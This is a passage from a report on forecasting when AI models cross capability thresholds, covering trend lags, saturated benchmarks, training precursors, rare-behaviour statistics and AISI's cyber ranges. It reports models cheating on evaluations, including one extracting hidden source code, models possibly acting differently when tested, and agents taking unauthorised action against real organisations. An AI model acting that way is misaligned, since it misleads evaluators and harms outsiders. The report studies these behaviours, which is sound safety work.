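The trend may therefore be a poor guide to messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated 80% horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one reported at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If horizons double every four months, those gaps amount to at least 20 months of progress. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the forecasts. These results are a strong reason not to use dates extrapolated from a benchmark to predict when AI could carry out a whole research project. They matter less for a threshold such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, because that work resembles the benchmark tasks and the attacker can easily tell whether the attack worked.

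### Why a faster trend shows up late

Suppose the doubling time suddenly falls from eight months to four. Individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so about two-thirds of them are within a factor of 1.4 of it. After t months, capability has risen by t/4 doublings, while the old trend predicted t/8, so the gap is t/8 doublings.

A cautious forecaster might wait until capability is two standard deviations (one doubling) above the forecast before deciding that the trend has changed. That takes eight months, by which time capability has grown fourfold instead of the predicted twofold. Even then, a single new model has only an even chance of being that far above the forecast, because half of all models fall below the new trend.

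Testing several models helps because their individual errors partly cancel. The average of n models scatters by 1/√n as much as a single model.

| Models released together | Wait for a gap of two standard deviations | Actual growth | Forecast growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 months | 4.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 4 | 4 months | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 16 | 2 months | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |

Developers spread their releases out, so some models come out soon after the trend changes. These models are less informative because they differ little from the old trend. With one new model a month, a forecaster who gives later models more weight needs about six months to detect the change. Eight times as many models would only roughly halve that time.

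These waits assume that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly. If the old line came from nine models released four months apart, with the same scatter, the true doubling time could plausibly have been anything from 6.4 to 10.8 months. Allowing for this, a single model would take about eleven months to stand out, and by then capability would have grown almost sevenfold instead of the forecast 2.6-fold. Averaging also can't remove errors that all the models share, such as a wrong estimate of how long a human needs for one of the few long tasks.

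A lower limit would cause more false alarms. At two standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 24 models lands above the limit by luck is about 42%. Waiting for two models in a row to land above it reduces this chance to about 1% but delays the alarm.

Tracking only the best models creates another kind of false alarm. If four equally capable models come out in the same quarter, the best score among them will be about half a doubling above the trend on average, just by chance. A forecaster who compares that score with a line through all earlier models will see an acceleration that hasn't happened. If the doubling time really fell from eight months to four, it would take four months to produce a gap that large. Comparing best scores with earlier best scores removes this bias only if the number of releases stays constant. If releases rise from four a quarter to ten, chance adds another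 quarter of a doubling to the best score on average.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, addressed this problem in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It repeated its analysis with all the main numbered releases instead of only the record-setting models, and again with values interpolated for each day between records, so that a busy period of releases would not look like faster progress. Its broad conclusions stayed the same. The best model still matters most for judging danger, but its true capability is probably a little below its score.

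### The revisions to AISI's cyber trend

In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time for hacking tasks at eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months and dated the faster trend to late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. If the February figures are right, AISI was still using the slower estimate about a year after the faster trend had begun.

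In May 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Two such results in a row are better evidence of a faster trend than one, but they are not fully independent because both depend on the same few long tasks.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. A rough extrapolation from that model reaches eight hours at about the end of 2028 on the eight-month trend, and in the late summer of 2027 on the 4.7-month trend. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six is a small sample, and the tasks might happen to suit these models. Still, a forecaster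 who had switched promptly to the faster trend in February would have predicted success on these tasks more than a year too late.

AISI's method may also understate growth. To keep results comparable, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges, and recent models gain disproportionately from bigger token budgets. The trend for an attacker with plenty of money could therefore be steeper than the one AISI plots. A later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI first tested, so a chart with one point per model release can miss some progress.

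### Epoch AI and the acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that the best score had begun rising about 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

Epoch AI therefore had 20 months of later data when it dated the change to April. METR's researchers had suspected an acceleration by March 2025, so the change did not go unnoticed for all 20 months. But a forecaster who waited for clear evidence would have used the slower trend for much of that time.

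The date of the break is uncertain. A later Epoch AI analysis dated the faster trend from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and found that the index had since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Fitting a single bend to the data can place the bend too early if the new models also brought a one-off jump. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that real accelerations may be more gradual than this method assumes. They also advise caution about scores from before 2023, which affect the slope of the earlier line.

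*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested which kind of curve would have forecast best. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and measured how well each predicted later scores, mainly over the next six months. On the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests, a pair of lines predicted best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. But nobody could have drawn the second line before reasoning models existed. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test is good evidence of a faster pace but doesn't establish the exact rate.

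Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. A forecaster concerned with a harm that depends on laboratory work or persuasion can't assume that progress in those skills sped up at the same time.

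### A change that outsiders could not see

A later acceleration was harder to see from outside. METR studied Anthropic's internal research from August to October 2026 and reported in November that the company's models had been improving much faster since October 2025. Their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The public learned of the change about thirteen months after the date METR gave for it.

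Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see one large step at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. That reading doesn't fit the data once the unreleased models are included. An outside forecaster can therefore take longer than the company's staff to recognise that a trend has broken, even if both use the same method.

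METR estimates the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would be a return to a normal pace. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

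### When a test runs out of difficult tasks

A saturated test can hide an acceleration. Suppose models come out every four months with true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, but the test can't measure anything above 16. If the forecaster records the last three models as 16 hours, the best-fitting line has a doubling time of eight months, twice the true value. Leaving out the last two models gives the right slope but discards the newest evidence, so the forecaster wouldn't notice if the pace changed again. The forecaster does best to record those two models as "at least 16 hours" and use a fitting method that accepts lower bounds.

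METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until its November update. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for METR's estimate of Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration around that model could be a statistical artefact.

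Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026 that METR's test was saturated only at a 50% success rate and had plenty of room left at 80%. Forecasters can follow the 80% horizon for longer, because models take longer to reach the test's limit at that success rate. But AISI already uses 80%, and it also found success rates near 100% on its longest tasks. Switching to 80% also doesn't help if a model could cause the harm by succeeding only occasionally.

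Cheating makes the top of the scale even less certain. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of similar length, solves four properly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 67% if they discard those attempts, and 80% if they count them as successes. The 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. A forecaster who changes the rule between models could therefore mistake the effect of the new rule for a break in the trend. No rule suits every purpose, because a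 model that cheats by hacking the scoring system fails the task but shows some hacking skill.

Adding longer tasks narrows the uncertainty range. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, because having experts spend days on each task is slow and expensive. METR also needs at least one or two weeks to test each model and skips some releases, and both add to the recognition lag.

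In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 using five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Such tasks can show what one model can do, but they add a point to a trend only if earlier models have attempted them too. When METR enlarged its task set in January, it could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models measured on the old set, partly because some were no longer available. Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, so a forecaster could join the two series with some confidence. With fewer models in common, it would be hard to distinguish the effect of changing the test from a change in the pace of progress.

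## Looking for early signs in training and in smaller models

When every model so far has scored zero on an ability, there is no trend to extrapolate. Some researchers therefore look for signs that appear before ordinary scores start to rise.

### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks could get every training example right, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly start getting those right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reproduced it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using addition that wraps around at 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, then rose to nearly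 100%.

They then took the finished network apart to see how it adds. It converts each number into an angle and adds the angles, much as the hand of a clock would. To score each possible answer c to the sum a + b, it adds up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The cosine is 1 for the right answer for every whole number k. With only one value of k, some wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high. The network mainly uses five values, so a wrong answer that scores nearly 1 on one of them can still score lower on the others.

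Once they knew the five values, Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run, deleting those five components from the network's output at each point and measuring how much worse it did on the training sums. For the first 1,400 passes this did little harm, because the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the deletion did increasing harm, while the ordinary error on both training sums and new ones stayed flat. The visible jump in performance came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded. Training pushed the weights towards smaller values, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does.

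This measure would have shown the ability growing for some 8,000 passes before the score changed, but nobody could have had it in time, because the five values came from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that researchers typically analyse the mechanism at the end of training and then apply the measure to earlier stages.

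Nanda and colleagues also tried measures that require less knowledge. One, the concentration of the weights on a few values of k, rose sharply only around the jump. The total size of the weights began to fall much earlier, but weights can shrink for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

### Induction heads and the simpler head that forms first

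A forecaster has to know the precursor before the training run starts. One well-studied case involves induction heads in language models. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens, and an induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once, an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor" the next time "Mrs" appears.

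This takes two stages. In an early layer, a previous-token head gives each token a record of the one before it, so "Okafor" carries the record "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, finds the token with that record and copies "Okafor". The induction head can't work without these records, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 transformers. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when its induction heads formed. Before the change, using context lowered the models' loss by less than 0.15, which corresponds to making the right token at most 16% more likely. Afterwards, it lowered the loss by about 0.4, making the right token about 49% more likely.

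### A forecast for each training run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* turns this sequence into a forecasting test. Its author, Gunner Levi Howe, trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages. The runs differed only in their random choices. Howe counted the copying ability as present once repetition lowered a model's loss by at least 2 in two consecutive tests, a drop that makes the right token about seven times as likely. The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training.

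The warning sign was the previous-token head reaching a set score. The runs showed this sign in almost the same order as they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The sign came a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the training needed to reach it. A rule based on the model's overall loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that a sign gives early warning, because a sign that appears while the ability is already emerging can also rank the runs correctly.

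Howe used half the runs to set a margin of error. The resulting forecast windows, typically 300 steps wide, contained the event in all 15 of the other runs. Earlier runs alone would have given a range of about 1,750 steps, so watching for the sign made the forecast roughly six times as precise.

After fixing the rule, Howe carried out new training runs for two blind tests. The forecast window contained the event in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 out of 10 with a new artificial language. These results are good, but the samples are small. A rule that was right only 74% of the time would still score 10 out of 10 about once in 20 tries. Howe also trained models that could not gain the ability, because their text had no repetition or they had only one layer, and none of them set off the alarm.

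The rule then failed a test that Howe had designed to break it. In another artificial language, the previous token helped to predict the next one even without repetition, so a previous-token head was useful even to a model that couldn't copy. Howe trained ten models that could not learn to copy in this language, and the rule raised a false alarm for all ten. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same moment removed all ten false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe could specify this extra condition beforehand because Howe had designed the test, whereas a developer would have to guess what else a precursor might be useful for.

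The lead did not stay fixed at 975 steps either. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the weights, more than doubled the lead, as did halving the number of examples per step. But across 80 runs, the sign appeared after a fairly constant fraction of the steps needed to reach the ability, with a median of 84%. Howe therefore proposed a new rule that the ability arrives at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step number at which the sign appeared. The rule held in all five runs of a third blind test.

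Nobody has shown that this fraction applies to large models. If it did, and an ability appeared on the last day of a 90-day training run, the sign would appear on about day 76. That would leave two weeks, which is long enough to pause the run or arrange extra tests, but too short to install precautions that take five months.

All of this comes from one preprint about one ability, in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Howe published each rule before running the test, but no outside body held the records. Howe also examined seven series of publicly released models from three families, and the precursor came first in all three. But the public copies are too far apart in training to measure well how early it appeared. In one family, the ability was absent after 1 billion tokens and present in the next copy, at 21 billion.

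A monitor can also detect a change well without giving advance warning of it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested an alarm for emergent misalignment, in which extra training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly more generally. The alarm was meant to go off when the rate of bad behaviour passed 6%. In the 24 runs where the alarm went off and the rate passed 6%, the alarm came early in four, late in four and at the same time as the crossing in 16.

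### Training small models on the task

Developers can also look for early signs in smaller models, which cost less to train. Snell and colleagues' forecasts of larger models rely on fine-tuning, or further training a model on examples of one task. Fine-tuning lets a model do better than chance at the task while it is still too weak to do so from a few examples in a prompt. The more examples it trains on, the weaker the model can be and still beat chance.

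Snell and colleagues described the scores with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, and E is the loss below which scores begin to rise. B is the score of a model that has not reached the bend, and A sets the slope after it. They found that the bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k(log D)<sup>α</sup> + C.

They fine-tuned copies of a model with 3 billion weights on different amounts of data to fit k, α and C. Then they extended the curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt, to estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They checked the estimate against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The table converts their results into months, assuming that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

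| Task | How much more compute the larger model needed | Equivalent notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU examinations | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times | 5 months |

On all four tasks, the predicted bend was within 0.1 of the true loss. That may be less precise than it sounds, because a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check, about when models in the LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems. The largest of these models, with 70 billion weights, scored 0.16% on them. The predicted bend was only about 0.15 below that model's loss, which corresponded to a model with 325 billion weights. An error of 0.1 would be a large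 part of that 0.15 gap.

The method is also hard to apply to a threshold that counts what a model can do under strong elicitation, because extra training is itself a form of elicitation. If a developer fine-tunes a small model to forecast when a larger one will be able to plan a cyberattack, and the small model succeeds, anyone who can fine-tune that small model already has the ability. The forecast then gives the date by which an attacker could use the larger model without any extra training.

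Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the bend, and they warn that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. They also note that their fourfold range in compute is far short of the thousandfold range over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on a task where small models already had some success.

### Predicting one test from others

Forecasters outside AI companies usually can't train a series of models, but they can use the scores of existing ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this general ability rose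 in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.

To predict success on a harder task, Ruan and colleagues used an S-shaped curve that relates the three dimensions to success on that task. They fitted the curve to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. The tasks included four on which Wei and colleagues had reported jumps: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With many more models plotted, the jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the weaker models were often enough to predict where success would rise. The same method predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two sets of agent tasks. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024. By September they could check them against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion weights, and the predictions held up well.

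This is strong evidence that abilities on ordinary tests rise together, which helps anyone trying to infer a dangerous ability from general progress. But the forecasts start from the stronger model's scores on the standard benchmarks. Forecasting a model that does not exist yet means predicting those scores first, and any error carries over. Some of the weaker models also have to do slightly better than chance on the harder task, or there is no trend to fit a curve to. The 97% refers to variation among the chosen benchmarks, which covered subjects such as common sense, mathematics and programming, so a dangerous skill that depends on something else could lie outside all three dimensions.

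### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A finished model may do something so rarely that its developer never sees it in testing, although it will happen once millions of people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how often this will occur from a much smaller sample of queries. For each query, they measure the probability that a random answer would show the behaviour, rather than only recording whether one did. This probability can be tiny without being zero.

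The risk comes mostly from the few queries with the highest p, so the task is to predict how high p gets in a larger sample. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a few decades of records. The theory says that, under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the bulk of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the score

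ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. With a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls in a straight line at high scores. If that line is aψ + b, then the score that only one query in n exceeds satisfies

log(1/n) = aψ + b, so ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and then put in a larger n.

The rule is simpler if p is written as 10<sup>−x</sup>. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, x shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in a hundred has a p of at least 0.01%, and one in a thousand has a p of at least 0.1%. Then x has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the developer can extrapolate by multiplying x by 0.75 for each further tenfold increase in queries.

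| Number of queries | x | Probability p for the riskiest query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5% |

The behaviour can become likely overall while remaining unlikely for each query. In this example, if people send 100,000 queries and get one answer to each, the riskiest 1% alone give about a 40% chance that the behaviour occurs at least once. A developer who took one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably not have seen it.

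Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method by using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for samples of up to 90,000. For specific harmful answers, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some forecasts were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller but more realistic test, where they sampled many answers to each query and counted those containing key information, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

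The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as the developer used in the test. Attackers change their queries until something works, so the risk may grow faster than forecast. The forecast also applies to one finished model and cannot be used to predict what the next one will do.

### Abilities nobody has thought of

All these methods start from an ability that somebody has already named, so they can't be used to look for precursors of an ability that nobody has thought of. Howe had to know which head to watch, Snell and colleagues needed examples of the task to train on, and Jones and colleagues needed a way to recognise the behaviour.

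This objection is weaker for dangerous thresholds, because developers write those thresholds down. A company that has defined a level of hacking skill already knows to watch for hacking. But Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Fine-tuning and comparison with other tests avoid this problem, since neither requires knowing what happens inside the model. Howe's method also needs comparison runs in which the model cannot gain the ability, to measure false alarms, and the developer of a very large model normally has only one run.

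The objection remains strong for harms that no threshold covers. The best answer would be a general warning sign that some new ability is forming, even if it didn't show which one. Howe tried something close to this in networks that grok, using a measure that required no labelled examples. The measure at first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test, and it turned out to have been responding largely to Howe's changes to the training procedure.

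Bengio and colleagues reported disagreement over how unpredictable sudden leaps in capability are. This may be partly because people have different leaps in mind. The successes here all concern abilities that researchers had already seen in other models, or behaviour they had specified in advance.

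## Testing whether the threshold has been crossed

Testers can give a trained model the task that defines the threshold and see whether it succeeds. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded on another attempt, in a better harness or with a larger budget.

### What a run of failures rules out

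Suppose a model's true success rate is p and testers make n independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. After ten failures, the testers can dismiss a success rate of 50%, which would produce such a run only about once in a thousand times. They can't dismiss a rate of 10%, which would produce it 35% of the time. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would have given the observed result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate left is

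p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

| Failures, with no success | Highest plausible success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

Beyond about 20 failures, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of failures, so halving it takes twice as many tests.

After ten failed attempts in testing, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need many more attempts than the attacker. To be confident that the attacker's overall chance of success is below one half, they need about 4.3 failures for every attempt the attacker can make, or 87 failures if the attacker has 20 attempts. To be confident that it is below 10%, they need about 28 failures per attempt, or 569 for the same attacker.

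The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. That is reasonable for repeated attempts at one task in one harness, but the result does not carry over to other tasks, because tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on a single attempt. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 96% of them within four attempts. It solved 68.7% within four, so it must have failed repeatedly on some tasks while solving others easily. Similarly, ten failures against one simulated network put a bound on the model's success rate against that network, but testers learn little from them about other networks.

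### One model in two harnesses

Better elicitation can suddenly make an upper bound on a model's success rate irrelevant. In Bengio and colleagues' example of adding large numbers, 100 failures with a simple prompt would have put that rate below 3%, but the bound would have held only until researchers prompted the model to work step by step.

A more recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way through unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the day in September 2026 when OpenAI began releasing it. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which favours no developer, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing long sessions. OpenAI says the difference is two settings that better match real use and do not specifically target the test. If a company had set a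 threshold at 90%, the model would have crossed it only in the second harness.

The standard harness score is better for comparing models from different developers. The higher score is a better guide to whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, because judging that requires knowing what the model can do with the best tools an attacker could obtain.

Ordinary limits on a test can have a similar effect. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, from 20 flaws dating from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, but according to a footnote, a limit of 300 turns had held it back, and it scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. OpenAI also removed a six-hour limit from a related test, ExploitGym, but reported that this had little impact because the models worked quickly. Testers can't always know beforehand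 which limit is holding a model back, so they have to try relaxing each one.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so its score may not reflect what it would do in real use.

Testers also have to read the record of what a model did before they count a success, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

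Strong elicitation can also make a test dangerous, because testers give the model capable tools and remove its safeguards. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. Testers can reduce this danger by cutting the model off from the internet, but it may then lack information and tools that a real attacker would have.

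### The Last Ones

The cyber ranges that AISI used in 2026 illustrate most of these difficulties. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, did not complete it in any of its 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

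On its own, the rise from no completions to three is weak evidence of a new ability. By the formula above, Opus 4.6's true success rate could have been as high as 26%. If the three successes had been distributed at random among the twenty attempts, all three would have gone to Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

The step counts are more informative because every attempt contributes to them, including the failures. They rose by a little over a third, a much smaller change than the one in completions. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failed step, an average of 16 steps would correspond to about two completions in ten, and an average of 22 to four or five. Both models completed fewer attempts than that, which suggests that some of the later steps were harder than the rest. Still, someone who saw that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through could have expected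 a model to finish before long, which its ten failures alone would have given little reason to expect.

Later results confirmed that Mythos Preview's success was not just luck. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded six times, up from three for the original. It also gives GPT-5.5 three successes in ten, rather than two. With so few attempts, a difference of one success means little, and even the rise from three to six could easily be luck.

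AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and the test had not measured what it could do beyond that point. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

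AISI also recognised that these ranges lacked active defenders and much of the security software that real networks have. It expected undefended ranges to soon become too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and planned harder ones.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, imitates the computer network of an invented company whose research is commercially sensitive. AISI and the American security firm SpecterOps built it together, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The range has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a route to the goal. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test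 in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unrelated technical fault cut short one further run.

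The formula for failures also works in reverse. After n successes and no failures, the lowest plausible success rate is 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which gives 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The upper bound for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how many attempts it made. Ten failures would put it at 26%, five at 45% and three at 63%. Even with three failures, the plausible ranges for the old and new models would not overlap. If an old and a new model were equally capable, and three of their 14 attempts failed, all three failures would belong to the old model only once in 364 times. This is far stronger evidence of a difference between two models than the completions on The Last Ones.

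The difference is real, but the test is weaker evidence of how well either Astra model would do against an actual company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists AISI's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates.

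The most awkward caveat is that AISI misconfigured the network, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, though still no login credentials. The models therefore began as if someone had already got partly inside, so their success does not show that they could have got in from outside. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's own review had missed the error. The error made the range easier than planned, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, it does not explain why only the newer models solved the range. AISI plans to fix the error and test models from both outside and inside the network.

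Not all of these caveats make the result less worrying. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure a capability, although it overstates what a member of the public could do with the released model. Real companies usually have more complicated networks than Zero Energy, but they also have the old and badly maintained systems that it lacked. Better harnesses, larger budgets or human guidance could have improved the results. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for the models' skill on this network but would be misleading for their chances against a defended one, because nobody was defending this network.

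AISI could have afforded many more tests, but time is a bigger obstacle. Help Net Security gives the median cost of a run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, the 149 runs needed to bring a bound down to 2% would cost about $25,000, though failed runs might cost more because the model keeps working until its budget runs out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so 149 runs would take about three months one after another. Testers would need to run many copies of the network in parallel.

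Building the test took longer still. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had estimated in February, a five-month project lasts slightly more than one doubling. If a range were twice as demanding as the best model could manage when work began, it would be within reach of the best model by the time it was ready. To stay out of reach for another year, it would have to be about twelve times as demanding as that first model could manage. Models had outperformed AISI's trend even before Zero Energy.

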